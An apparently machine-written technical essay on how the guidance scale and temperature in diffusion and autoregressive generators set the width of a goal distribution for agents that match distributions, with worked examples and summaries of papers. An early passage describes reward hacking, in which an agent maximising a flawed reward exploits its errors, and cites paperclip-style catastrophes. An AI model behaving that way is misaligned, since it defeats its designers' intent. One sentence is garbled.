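# Guidance scale and temperature as controls on how sharp a generated goal distribution is

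## Goals stated as distributions, and generators that supply them

The guidance scale and the temperature are two settings on generative models, the programs that produce images, video or text from a written prompt. Both settings change how much the outputs vary. Depending on the value, a hundred requests for a picture of a tidy desk can give a hundred fairly different desks or near-copies of a single desk. People who make pictures or text adjust the settings by eye or leave them at the default. When the outputs serve as the goal of an artificial agent, such as a robot or a program acting in a simulated world, the spread of the outputs becomes the spread of results that the agent tries to bring about.

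This only works if the agent's goal is a probability distribution, which is unusual. In reinforcement learning, the standard way to train agents by trial and error, a designer supplies a reward (a number for each outcome) and the agent learns to maximize the expected total reward.

### Matching a distribution instead of maximising a reward

Designers get rewards slightly wrong, and a strong maximiser exploits the errors. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold and loses his food, water and daughter. When a trained agent fails in this way, researchers call it reward hacking.

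The AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed a remedy in a 2022 blog post, "Don't argmax; distribution match". (Argmax means picking the option with the highest value.) The designer turns the reward into a target distribution, which gives more probability to outcomes with higher reward. The agent's behaviour produces its own distribution of outcomes, the achieved distribution, which the agent must bring as close to the target as it can.

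*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual conversion, in which the probability of an outcome is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Suppose that one way of clearing a desk has a reward of 2.0 and another has a reward of 1.9. A maximiser always picks the first. A matching agent picks the first about 52% of the time and the second about 48%, because e^2.0 is only about a tenth larger than e^1.9. If both rewards are multiplied by 100, the gap grows from 0.1 to 10, the first way gets more than 99.99% of the probability, and matching is almost the same as maximising. More generally, the paper describes maximising expected utility as the limit of matching as the target becomes very sharp. The wider the target, the more matching differs from the maximising it is meant to replace.

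Millidge prefers matching to maximising mainly because the reward may contain errors. If many outcomes are broadly acceptable, a matching agent gives each of them a serious chance, whereas a maximiser goes to the exact optimum. When the reward is learned from data or measured with noise, that optimum is likely to be an anomaly. He compares this to the typical set, a concept from information theory that a biased coin illustrates. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. An agent that maximises probability would produce that sequence, even though its probability is only about 6 in 10^23. Nearly all real sequences have between 50 and 70 heads, and an agent that matches the coin's distribution would produce sequences like those.

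He also points out that matching amounts to maximising reward with a bonus for variety in the outcomes, and that many imagined AI catastrophes, such as a universe full of paperclips, have very little variety. This second argument seems weaker to me than the first would be a natural reaction, and

 a fair one: entropy, the measure of variety, records how spread out the outcomes are and nothing about their quality. An agent certain to bring about something excellent has no variety in its outcomes either.

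Millidge's remaining reason is practical: once a goal is a probability distribution, designers can use ordinary Bayesian statistics to infer it from data and keep track of their uncertainty about it. In a related argument, Yun, Kim and colleagues argue in *Alignment as Distribution Learning* that the standard objective for training language models on human preferences encourages degenerate, deterministic solutions, and they recast the training as learning a distribution.

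An agent that matches a target distribution reproduces everything in it, including its mistakes. If the target assigns a 1% probability to a disaster, an agent that matches it perfectly will cause the disaster one time in a hundred.

### Entropy and the two KL divergences

Comparing targets needs a measure of width. The entropy of a distribution over separate outcomes is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

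and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Take a robot that puts a mug either to the left or to the right of a keyboard. If it does each half the time, the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow. At 90% left and 10% right it is 0.47 bits, and at 100% left it is zero. A sharp distribution is one with low entropy.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one distribution lies from another. In the discrete form that *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, it is

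KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

The KL divergence between p and q is zero only when they are the same. It averages over the first distribution, so swapping the two generally changes its value. KL(achieved ‖ target), the mode-seeking direction, grows large when the agent does things that are improbable under the target, while KL(target ‖ achieved), the mode-covering direction, grows large when the agent neglects things that are probable under the target.

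| Target (left / right) | Achieved (left / right) | Mode-seeking KL | Mode-covering KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 0.92 bits | 2.33 bits |
| 50% / 50% | 100% / 0% | 1 bit | infinite |
| 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 2.33 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 100% / 0% | 50% / 50% | infinite | 1 bit |

If a robot ignores half of a uniform target distribution, the mode-seeking KL divergence is only 1 bit, but the mode-covering KL is infinite. Infinite divergences also arise in practice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a target that keeps only the language model outputs that pass a yes-or-no test, and proves that the mode-seeking KL cannot serve as an objective for it, however one tunes the training. The mode-covering KL can be used instead.

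Hafner and colleagues use the mode-seeking direction for agents, and they split it into two parts:

KL(achieved ‖ target) = E[−log target(x)] − H(achieved),

where E is the average over what the agent does. The first part draws the agent towards outcomes that are probable under the target, and the second rewards variety. Without the second part the agent would simply settle on the most probable outcome, a difference that Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control*, treat as one between divergence objectives and evidence objectives.

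### How generators draw samples

A diffusion model, the usual generator for images and video, makes a picture by removing noise. A neural network is first trained to estimate the random noise added, in varying amounts, to real pictures. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise at each step, so the rough layout appears before the detail. Each step relies on the score, ∇ log p(x), the gradient of the log density, which *Fractals made Practical* (2026) describes as the direction in which log-probability rises most steeply. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) links the score to denoising: in the simplest case, the best estimate of the clean value is the noisy value plus the noise variance times the score. For example, if clean values follow a bell curve around 0 with variance 1, and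 the noise also has variance 1, then noisy values have variance 2. The score at a noisy value of 3 is therefore −1.5, and the estimate is 1.5. For a picture, the estimate is an average over every clean picture that could lie behind the noise. This average is blurry, so the sampler takes small steps. Different starting noise leads to different pictures.

An autoregressive model, the usual kind for text, works through a sequence one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network takes the tokens so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. The sampler draws one at random, adds it to the end, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

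p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If "shelf" has probability 0.6 after "put the books on the", and a full stop has probability 0.5 after that, the ending "shelf." has probability 0.3. Some image generators work in the same way, with tokens that stand for parts of a picture. Lai and colleagues explain that maximum-likelihood training of such a model minimises the mode-covering KL divergence from the data to the model, which is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something in the data. Training therefore favours breadth, and the Kempner Institute's *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* encourages it further with a term that penalises a language model for completions too similar to one another.

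A prompt c replaces the unconditional distribution p(x) over everything the generator has learned to produce with the conditional distribution p(x|c). In a diffusion model, the network receives the prompt as an extra input at every denoising step, so sampling follows the score of p(x|c). Developers usually blank out the prompt in about a tenth of the training examples so that one network learns both distributions. In a language model, the prompt is the beginning of the text, and the probabilities of all later tokens depend on it.

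### A prompt as a goal

Millidge's proposal requires the designer to write down a distribution over outcomes. This can't be done by hand for something like a room or a desk, because nobody can list all the possible arrangements, let alone give each a probability. The user can instead give a generator a few words and draw as many samples as they like, and the samples show a range of acceptable results.

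Roboticists already use half of this idea. The survey *Diffusion Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes systems that generate a target arrangement of objects from a prompt, for jobs such as laying a dinner table or clearing a kitchen counter. An early example is *DALL-E-Bot* (Kapelyukh, Vosylius and Johns, 2022). Its robot photographs a table, lists the objects it detects, and sends the list as a prompt to the image generator DALL-E 2. It receives a batch of pictures, discards those with the wrong number of objects or with overlapping ones, picks the picture whose objects best resemble the real ones, and moves the real objects to match. Part of the appeal was that users didn't need to supply a goal image, since they may have to tidy the objects themselves before they can photograph one.

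Forty people rated the robot's finished arrangements of a dining table, an office desk and some fruit from 1 to 10, and the mean rating was 8.46. Lining the objects up in a row scored 3.52. A version of the robot that used the first generated picture without filtering scored 5.95, so a fair share of the generated pictures were not worth using as goals.

The robot draws a batch of pictures and keeps one, rather than matching a distribution. According to *PACA* (2024), a single generated image is the typical goal in this kind of work. RLZero, which has an agent imitate generated video, comes closer to matching a distribution. Yet when Kapelyukh and colleagues asked ten people, left-handed and right-handed, to lay a table and name any other positions they would be happy with, the acceptable positions fell into several separate clusters. One picture cannot show all of these clusters, but a batch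 might.

How well a batch of samples conveys the goal distribution depends on the sampler. The guidance scale, γ, weights the network's prompted prediction against its unprompted one, and γ = 1 gives plain sampling from p(x|c). The temperature, T, raises probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one, so values below 1 favour what is already likely. Lai and colleagues note that the guidance scale plays no part in training. The user chooses it when drawing samples, and values above 1 typically make the samples match the prompt more closely but reduce their diversity.

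That trade makes sense for a person who wants one good picture, but it silently changes the goal of an agent that matches the samples. Kapelyukh and colleagues describe their prompt, image mask and filter in detail, but don't report a guidance scale. The omission does little harm when the goal is a single image. If a robot used the same pipeline to match a distribution, though, the width of its goal would depend on a setting that nobody had chosen for that purpose.

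### The tidy desk

The effect of each setting is easy to calculate in a small example with invented probabilities. A user tells a robot to leave "a tidy desk", and the desk can end up in one of four states.

| Outcome | With the prompt, p(x\|c) | Without the prompt, p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| A: books stacked | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B: books on the shelf | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C: books in the drawer | 0.10 | 0.05 |
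| D: still untidy | 0.10 | 0.65 |

With a real generator, someone would have to estimate such numbers by generating pictures and sorting them. A hundred pictures would estimate the share of D with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

The prompt multiplies the probability of A by 2.5, of B by 3 and of C by 2, and cuts the probability of D to less than a sixth of its original value. This makes the distribution less sharp, raising its entropy from 1.42 to 1.69 bits, because most unprompted desks in this example are untidy and the prompt spreads most of that probability over three kinds of tidiness.

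A robot that maximised probability under the prompted distribution would stack the books every time. A robot that matched the distribution would also use the shelf and the drawer, and would leave the desk untidy one time in ten, because the target gives D that probability. Sharpening the target can make D very unlikely, but it also changes the relative probabilities of A, B and C. The guidance scale and the temperature change them in different ways.

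## The guidance formula and the distribution it aims at

Guidance began as a way to make generated pictures fit their labels better. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) wanted diffusion models to catch up with GANs, an older kind of image generator. They suspected that GANs were ahead partly because they had a control that improved individual pictures by reducing variety, which diffusion models lacked. To provide a similar control for diffusion models, they used classifier guidance, which relies on a second network that recognises what a picture shows.

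### Guidance with a classifier

A classifier estimates p(c|x), the probability that the label c belongs to the picture x. Bayes' rule connects it to the conditional and unconditional distributions:

p(x|c) = p(x) · p(c|x) / p(c)

Take the logarithm of both sides and then the gradient with respect to the picture. The term p(c) is the same for every picture, so it drops out:

∇ log p(x|c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c|x)

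The left side is the score a sampler needs to draw pictures with the label. The right side gives a way to compute that score using a generator trained without labels and a classifier. At each denoising step, the sampler adds the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for the label to the unconditional score.

Dhariwal and Nichol tried this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes. The classifier gave the finished pictures a probability of around 50% of belonging to the intended class, yet to the eye they didn't match it. When the researchers multiplied the classifier's gradient by a constant s well above 1, that probability rose to nearly 100% and the pictures matched. Multiplying the gradient changes the target. Since s · ∇ log p(c|x) is the gradient of log p(c|x)^s, the sampler now follows the score of a distribution proportional to

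p(x) · p(c|x)^s

At s = 1 this is p(x|c). When s is above 1, probability shifts from ambiguous pictures to those that the classifier assigns to c with high probability.

### Guidance without a classifier

Using a classifier for guidance causes practical problems. An ordinary classifier won't work because the pictures it has to judge are still full of noise. Dieleman (2022), in *Guidance*, adds that most of what a picture contains has nothing to do with its label, so the classifier's gradient can point in arbitrary directions. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, worried that guided pictures might score well on quality merely by fooling classifiers. Following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, which alters a picture to fool a classifier, and the standard scores for picture quality also rely on classifiers.

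Ho and Salimans got rid of the classifier by using Bayes' rule in the other direction:

p(c|x) = p(c) · p(x|c) / p(x)

A generator that has learned both p(x|c) and p(x) therefore contains an implicit classifier. A label suits a picture if the picture is much more probable with the label than without it. In the desk example, suppose one training picture in ten is described as "a tidy desk", so p(c) = 0.1. The prompt multiplied the probability of stacked books by 2.5, so the implicit classifier gives a desk with stacked books a 25% chance of having that description. The chance is 30% for books on the shelf, 20% for books in the drawer and 1.5% for the untidy desk.

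Taking logarithms and gradients again gives

∇ log p(c|x) = ∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x)

The classifier's gradient has become a difference between two scores, and a single network can estimate both. Ho and Salimans tried blanking out the label in 10%, 20% and 50% of the training examples, and found that the first two shares worked about equally well and the third worse. During sampling, the network runs twice at each step, once with the label and once without. The sampler starts from the conditional estimate and adds w times the difference between the two, which comes to

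guided estimate = (1 + w) · conditional estimate − w · unconditional estimate

Suppose the network estimates the noise in one pixel as 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it. At w = 2, the sampler uses 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9. The prompt alone raises the estimate by 0.2, and guidance raises it by 0.6, three times as much.

Ho and Salimans caution that the derivation motivates the rule but doesn't prove that it works, which has to be shown by experiment. A trained network only approximates the two scores, and its design doesn't force its outputs to be the gradient of any log-probability. So in general, no classifier has a gradient equal to the difference that the sampler uses.

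### Which number is the guidance scale?

Setting γ = 1 + w turns the rule into

guided estimate = γ · conditional estimate + (1 − γ) · unconditional estimate

so γ = 0 ignores the prompt, γ = 1 is plain conditional sampling, and anything above 1 extrapolates past it. Published scales follow both conventions, and the letter does not reveal which. Ho and Salimans' w is γ − 1. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, also write w but mean γ, and so do Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, who list the published scales of popular image generators: 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses s for γ.

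Dhariwal and Nichol's s is harder to convert to γ, because they applied classifier guidance to two kinds of generator. With an unconditional generator, γ = s. With a conditional generator, which already receives the label, the label counts once before the classifier is applied, so γ = 1 + s. Ho and Salimans point out that the two methods should in theory give the same result when γ is the same, though Dhariwal and Nichol got their best results by guiding the conditional generator.

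In *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026) combine the estimates with weights 1 + β and −β, but write the corresponding distribution as p(x) · p(c|x)^β. The exponent on p(c|x) should be 1 + β. At β = 0, their sampling rule gives plain conditional sampling, whereas their formula gives p(x), which ignores the prompt.

The confusion matters to someone using the samples as a goal, because a setting of 2 copied from a paper may mean γ = 2 or γ = 3. The formula in the next part gives the untidy desk a probability of 0.65% in the first case and 0.04% in the second, a factor of 17.

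### The tilted distribution

Written in terms of scores, the rule is

γ · ∇ log p(x|c) + (1 − γ) · ∇ log p(x) = ∇ log [ p(x|c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ) ]

The expression in square brackets, rescaled to sum to one, is the tilted distribution. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, describe it as the implicit target of classifier-free guidance. An equivalent form is easier to interpret:

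tilted(x) ∝ p(x) · [ p(x|c) / p(x) ]^γ

The ratio is the factor by which the prompt raises or lowers the probability of an outcome. Multiplying p(x) by this factor once gives the prompted distribution, and setting γ = 3 applies the factor three times. Above γ = 1, the power on p(x) in the first form is negative, so for a given prompted probability, an outcome gets less weight the more common it is without the prompt. Ho and Salimans similarly describe guidance as raising the conditional likelihood of a sample and lowering its unconditional likelihood.

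For whole-number scales, the tilted distribution can also be read as requiring several people to agree. If three people independently judge a desk, each calling it tidy with the probability p(c|x) that the implicit classifier assigns, the chance that all three call it tidy is p(c|x)³. Among all desks, the ones that all three call tidy therefore follow the tilted distribution at γ = 3. Guidance at this scale changes the target from a desk that one person would call tidy to a desk that three people would all call tidy, which may well be an improvement for a goal. A scale of γ = 7.5 is stricter than requiring seven people to agree, and it starts to favour desks that nobody could fail to call tidy, which is a narrower idea than tidiness.

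The table applies the formula to the desk. The last column, for comparison, applies a temperature of 1/3 to the prompted distribution.

| Outcome | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 3 | γ = 7.5 | T = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: books stacked | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| B: books on the shelf | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| C: books in the drawer | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
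| D: still untidy | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.0004 | about 10^−9 | 0.006 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 0.78 |

With moderate guidance (γ = 3), a robot that matched the target would leave the desk untidy about once in 2,600 attempts, down from once in ten. All three kinds of tidiness would still occur, though the drawer would have a smaller share.

At γ = 7.5, the shelf is more likely than the stack. Stacking the books is the most common result under the prompt, but the prompt raises the shelf's probability by a factor of 3 and the stack's by only 2.5. Each extra unit of γ therefore multiplies the shelf's probability relative to the stack's by 1.2, and the shelf overtakes the stack at γ ≈ 3.8. As γ grows without limit, all the probability goes to the shelf because the prompt raises its probability by the largest factor, regardless of how common it is.

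Rare outcomes can therefore become the most likely ones. For example, a fifth state, in which the books stand on the desk in order of colour, might have a probability of 0.1% with the prompt and 0.01% without it, taken in each case from D. Its ratio is 10, the highest possible when one picture in ten carries the description. Its share is under 2% at γ = 3 but 84% at γ = 7.5. A robot with this second target would sort the books by colour most of the time, although only one prompted picture in a thousand shows that arrangement. Guidance trims outcomes that are about as likely without the prompt as with it, whether or not they are unusual.

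Lowering the scale below 1 widens the target distribution by moving it back towards p(x), which makes outcomes the prompt was meant to exclude more likely. At γ = 0.5 the entropy rises to 1.84 bits, but most of the added variety comes from the untidy desk, which now has a probability of 31%.

### Temperature compared with guidance

Temperature works on the prompted distribution alone. In the desk example, T = 1/3 cubes the four probabilities, to 0.125, 0.027, 0.001 and 0.001, and dividing by their sum gives the last column of the table. The most common arrangement rises to 81%, while the untidy desk and the drawer each fall to 0.6%. No temperature can separate these two, because they are equally probable under the prompt. Guidance separates them because the prompt raises the probability of the drawer and lowers that of the untidy desk.

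Guidance and temperature both produce distributions proportional to p(x|c)^a · p(x)^b, with a + b = 1 for guidance and b = 0 for temperature. They overlap only at a = 1, b = 0, which is plain conditional sampling. Temperature favours outcomes that are common given the prompt, while guidance favours outcomes that are more common with the prompt than without it. If p(x) were the same for every outcome, its power would cancel when the probabilities are rescaled, and γ = 3 would have the same effect as T = 1/3, but p(x) is far from uniform in real generators.

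Temperature and guidance differ most when the generator responds weakly to the prompt. Suppose that "a tidy desk" still gives an untidy one 40% of the time, with 30% for the stack, 20% for the shelf and 10% for the drawer, and that the unprompted probabilities are as before. The untidy desk is the most common outcome, so a temperature of 1/3 raises it to 64%. Guidance at γ = 3 lowers it to about 7%, because even a weak prompt makes untidy desks rarer than they are without it. This may be why people who make pictures find guidance so useful, and it is an advantage for goals too.

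Any temperature below 1 lowers the entropy unless all outcomes are equally likely, whereas raising γ above 1 can increase it. For example, a mug might stand to the left of the keyboard in 1% of unprompted pictures and in 10% of pictures of "a left-handed person's desk". At γ = 1, the entropy of the mug's position is 0.47 bits. At γ = 2, the mug is on the left 55% of the time and the entropy is 0.99 bits, nearly the maximum. At γ = 3, it is on the left 93% of the time and the entropy drops to 0.36 bits. So the guidance scale isn't a direct measure of sharpness, even when the sampler follows the formula exactly.

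People treat guidance scale and temperature as the same thing partly because guidance does contain a temperature. In p(x) · p(c|x)^γ, the power γ acts on the classifier's factor, p(c|x), as 1/T would, and Dieleman describes γ as an inverse temperature on that factor only. *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* (2024) calls 1/γ the "guidance temperature", which is accurate as long as the temperature is not taken to apply to p(x). Ho and Salimans present guidance as being in the spirit of low-temperature sampling, which fairly describes its purpose of producing fewer kinds of picture, each of higher quality.

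Guidance became popular partly because lowering the temperature in the ordinary way had failed. The obvious way to lower a diffusion model's temperature is to multiply its score by 1/T, because ∇ log p^(1/T) = (1/T) · ∇ log p. Dhariwal and Nichol tried this, and also tried reducing the random noise that the sampler adds at each step. Both methods produced smooth, blurry images that were less faithful and less varied. Dieleman also reports terrible results.

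Li, Aksan and colleagues (2026) explain part of the problem in *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting*. (Their γ is an inverse temperature, not a guidance scale.) If the pictures fall into separate clusters, scaling the score changes the clusters' relative weights correctly, but it also changes the spread within each cluster. When the temperature is raised to get more variety, as they wanted to do, the extra spread spoils the pictures. They correct for this by running the network as if the picture contained less noise than it does. In a test with three clusters weighted 80%, 10% and 10%, a temperature of 2 should give 59%, 21% and 21%, and their sampler produced 64%, 17% and 19%. A user can therefore have approximate temperature control over whole pictures, but this takes more than multiplying the score by a constant.

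A sampler can also apply both a guidance scale and a temperature. *CoBit* (2026), which generates text by diffusion over bits, first mixes the prompted and unprompted predictions using the guidance scale, then divides the resulting score by the temperature. If the formulas held exactly, this would give the tilted distribution raised to the power 1/T, but the paper says that its adjustments do not guarantee an exact power of the original probabilities.

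### A bell-curve example

In the desk example, guidance moves probability between separate outcomes. With a continuous quantity such as brightness, it also moves the centre. Say that brightness in unprompted pictures follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 4, written N(0, 4), and that the prompt "a brightly lit desk" changes it to N(2, 1). The product of powers of two bell curves is another bell curve whenever its variance comes out positive. Its inverse variance is

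1/variance = γ/1 − (γ − 1)/4

which at γ = 3 equals 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the variance is 0.4. The mean is the variance times the weighted sum of the original means, each divided by its own variance:

mean = 0.4 × (3 × 2/1 − 2 × 0/4) = 2.4

A temperature of 1/3 would give a similar variance, 0.33, and leave the mean at 2. Guidance gives a desk brighter than the average brightly lit desk, because extra brightness further distinguishes a picture from the unprompted ones. At γ = 7.5 the mean is 2.55 and the variance is 0.17. As γ grows, the mean approaches 2.67, the brightness at which the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) peaks, and the variance approaches zero. Ho and Salimans saw the same shift in tilted distributions they computed for three neighbouring bell-shaped classes in two dimensions. As guidance increased, each class moved away from the other two, and most of its probability gathered in a smaller region.

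A robot that adjusted the lamps to match this target would consistently overshoot. The designer might not mind a slightly brighter desk, but the same overshoot affects every feature that the prompt shifts, including ones the designer never thought about. A wider target would not fix this, because the target would still be centered in the wrong place.

The narrowing depends on the unprompted distribution being wider than the prompted one. If both had variance 1, with mean 0 for the unprompted distribution and 2 for the prompted one, the formula at γ = 3 would give N(6, 1), which is no narrower than the prompted distribution and is centred four standard deviations away from it. This cannot happen if both distributions are exact and come from the same data. A prompt that accompanies a fraction p(c) of the pictures can raise the probability of any picture by at most a factor of 1/p(c), whereas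 the ratio of these two bell curves grows without limit. A network's estimates of the two distributions need not obey this limit.

### What the ratio measures in a trained generator

In a trained generator, the ratio reflects both the meaning of the prompt and how well the network has learned each distribution. Karras and colleagues point out that the unprompted prediction is the harder task, since it has to cover every kind of picture, and that it usually gets only a small share of the training. The learned p(x) is therefore blurrier than the true one and spreads further into regions with no real pictures. Malformed pictures then have a low ratio, so guidance suppresses them whether or not they fit the prompt.

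Karras and colleagues show this with a small diffusion model trained on a branching two-dimensional shape that contains two classes. Without guidance, many samples land outside the shape. With γ = 4 these strays disappear, but so do samples near the border with the other class and whole branches of the shape. Multiplying the score by a constant instead, as a crude temperature, concentrates the samples in high-probability regions and leaves the outer branches empty. Karras and colleagues then replace the unprompted prediction with that of a smaller, less-trained network that receives the same label. This version, which they call autoguidance, removes the strays without systematically dropping any part of the shape.

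Removing malformed pictures from an agent's goal distribution would help, because a robot should not aim for a desk that could not exist. But the ordinary guidance scale can't remove them without also exaggerating the prompt, and a real generator's tilted distribution mixes the two effects in unknown proportions.

Backour and colleagues go further and doubt that the tilted distribution explains why guidance improves pictures, because autoguidance works even though both of its networks receive the same prompt, which leaves no difference in prompting to amplify. They also note that guided samplers do not draw from the tilted distribution. The derivation above treats x as a finished picture, but the sampler applies the rule to noisy ones, and adding noise and tilting "do not commute" (*What does guidance do?*, 2024). *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*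 (2026) still treats the tilted distribution over finished pictures as the natural reference for what guidance should produce, and measures the sampler's output against it.

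## What a guided sampler in fact draws

Samplers apply the guidance rule to noisy pictures, so a designer can't predict the effect of a guidance scale directly from the tilted formula. Exact solutions for a few simple cases show how much the samples can differ from the distribution that formula describes.

### Why tilting and adding noise do not commute

Suppose a mug's sideways position, in centimetres from its usual spot, follows N(0, 1) with the prompt and N(0, 4) without it. The prompt therefore narrows the distribution without moving its centre. The variances are the same as in the earlier brightness example, so the tilted distribution at γ = 3 again has variance 0.4.

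To reach this distribution by removing noise, a sampler would need the score of the noised tilted distribution at every noise level. When the noise has variance 1, that distribution has variance 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. But the sampler has only the scores of the noisy prompted distribution (variance 2) and the noisy unprompted one (variance 5), and mixing them gives inverse variance 3/2 − 2/5 = 1.1, or variance 0.91. The two variances differ because the sampler tilts after noise is added instead of before.

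The second figure is too small to be the variance of any noised distribution, because adding independent noise of variance 1 always gives a variance of at least 1. So at this noise level, the guided score is not the score of a noised version of any distribution, including the tilted distribution.

Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025) prove the same for a similar pair of bell curves in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, and they identify the term that the guidance rule leaves out. The correct score equals the guided score plus this term, which is γ − 1 times the gradient of a Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence. The divergence compares two guesses about the clean picture behind the current noisy one, one made with the prompt and one without. In the mug example at noise variance 1, the guided score is −1.1x and the missing term is +0.39x,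 which add up to the correct score, −x/1.4. The missing term pushes outwards, so without it the sampler pulls samples too hard towards the centre.

### Where the mug ends up

For bell curves one can follow the sampler all the way down. Let s be the variance of the remaining noise. A deterministic sampler, which uses no randomness after the starting noise, moves each sample according to dx/ds = −½ · score. Putting in the guided score gives

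dx/ds = (x/2) · [γ/(1+s) − (γ−1)/(4+s)]

and the solution is

x ∝ (1+s)^(γ/2) · (4+s)^((1−γ)/2)

The sampler starts at some very large noise variance S, where the samples themselves have variance S. By the time s reaches 0, x² has shrunk by the factor 4^(1−γ) / [(1+S)^γ · (4+S)^(1−γ)]. For large S the denominator is close to S, which cancels the starting variance and leaves

final variance = 4^(1−γ) = 1 · (1/4)^(γ−1)

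This gives the unprompted variance, 4, at γ = 0 and the prompted variance, 1, at γ = 1. At γ = 3 it gives 0.0625, less than a sixth of the tilted variance. Each extra unit of γ multiplies the variance by the ratio of the prompted variance to the unprompted one, whereas the tilted variance falls only about as fast as 1/γ.

Other samplers add a little fresh noise at every step, and the same kind of calculation gives their final variance as (4 − 4^(2−2γ)) / (3(2γ−1)).

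| γ | Tilted variance | Sampler with fresh noise | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.0625 |
| 7.5 | 0.17 | 0.095 | 0.0001 |

The tilted formula gives a variance of 0.0625 only when γ = 21. So a designer who chose γ = 3 using the formula, and then ran a deterministic sampler, would have specified a goal distribution as narrow as the one the formula gives for a scale seven times as high.

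The sampler can also move the mean too far. In the brightness example, the prompted mean was 2 and the tilted mean at γ = 3 was 2.4, but the deterministic sampler ends at a mean of 3.0, again with variance 0.0625. The tilted mean never exceeds 2.67 at any scale, so nearly all of the sampled desks would be brighter than that limit.

### Denoising with sharpening in between

The variance formulas generalise a calculation by Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, who used variances of 1 and 2. Pfrommer and colleagues credit Yilun Du and colleagues with noticing this flaw in guidance in 2023, and Bradley and Nakkiran then gave exact counterexamples. They compared DDPM, a standard sampler that adds fresh noise, with DDIM, a standard deterministic one. The two generate the same distribution without guidance but different ones with it, and neither of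 those is the tilted distribution. At high guidance scales in their example, DDPM has about half the tilted variance (the text of the paper has "twice", but its formulas give half), while DDIM's variance shrinks exponentially.

The other counterexample is more worrying for someone specifying a goal. Half of the unprompted outcomes cluster around −3 and half around +3, and the prompt selects the cluster at −3. The clusters barely overlap, so the prompt raises the probability of everything in the chosen cluster by the same factor, and tilting leaves the prompted distribution almost unchanged. Both guided samplers still shift the cluster, and DDIM also makes it lopsided. This happens because the clusters overlap at high noise, so the prompted and unprompted scores differ there even though they agree on clean outcomes.

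A guided sampler doesn't draw from the tilted distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran prove that, in the limit of very small steps, guided DDPM instead alternates between a predictor and a corrector. The predictor takes an unguided DDIM step towards the prompted distribution. The corrector then takes one step of Langevin dynamics, a method that reaches a chosen distribution by repeatedly following its score and adding noise. Here the chosen distribution is the tilted one at the current noise level, but with a scale of 2γ − 1 rather than γ. The scale is larger because DDPM uses the score at twice the strength that DDIM does. The predictor uses half of that strength without guidance, so the corrector has to supply all of the guidance with the other half.

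The theorem accounts for the middle column of the table quite well. At γ = 3, the corrector's target is the tilted distribution for a scale of 5, which has a variance of 0.25, and the final samples have a variance of 0.27. At γ = 7.5, the corrector's scale is 14, its target variance is 0.093, and the final samples have a variance of 0.095. The small differences remain because one step per noise level isn't enough for the corrector to reach its target distribution exactly.

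The theorem doesn't cover the deterministic samplers that people use more often. Bradley and Nakkiran note that guided DDPM and DDIM tend to behave similarly in practice, despite the exponential gap in theory, and they leave the reason as an open question. In a small test with three clusters, the two samplers became more alike when the clusters were wider and overlapped more. The mug example therefore shows that the samplers can disagree badly, but it isn't an estimate of how badly they disagree on pictures.

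### When a prompt allows several kinds of outcome

A single bell curve has only one cluster, so it can't show how guidance affects the balance between two kinds of outcome, such as stacking the books and shelving them. In November 2026, Pfrommer and colleagues published what is, to their knowledge, the first closed formula for a guided distribution when the prompted distribution has more than one cluster.

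Pfrommer and colleagues model the prompted distribution as a mixture of Gaussian clusters and the unprompted distribution as a single Gaussian. Textbook pictures of guidance usually show the reverse, an unprompted distribution with many clusters from which the prompt selects one. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that real generators look more like their model, because the unprompted prediction is only a coarse outline of the data. To make the mathematics tractable, they also assume that all the clusters share one covariance matrix Σ with the unprompted distribution, and that all the cluster centres μₖ lie at the same distance from the unprompted centre μ̄, measured in units of Σ.

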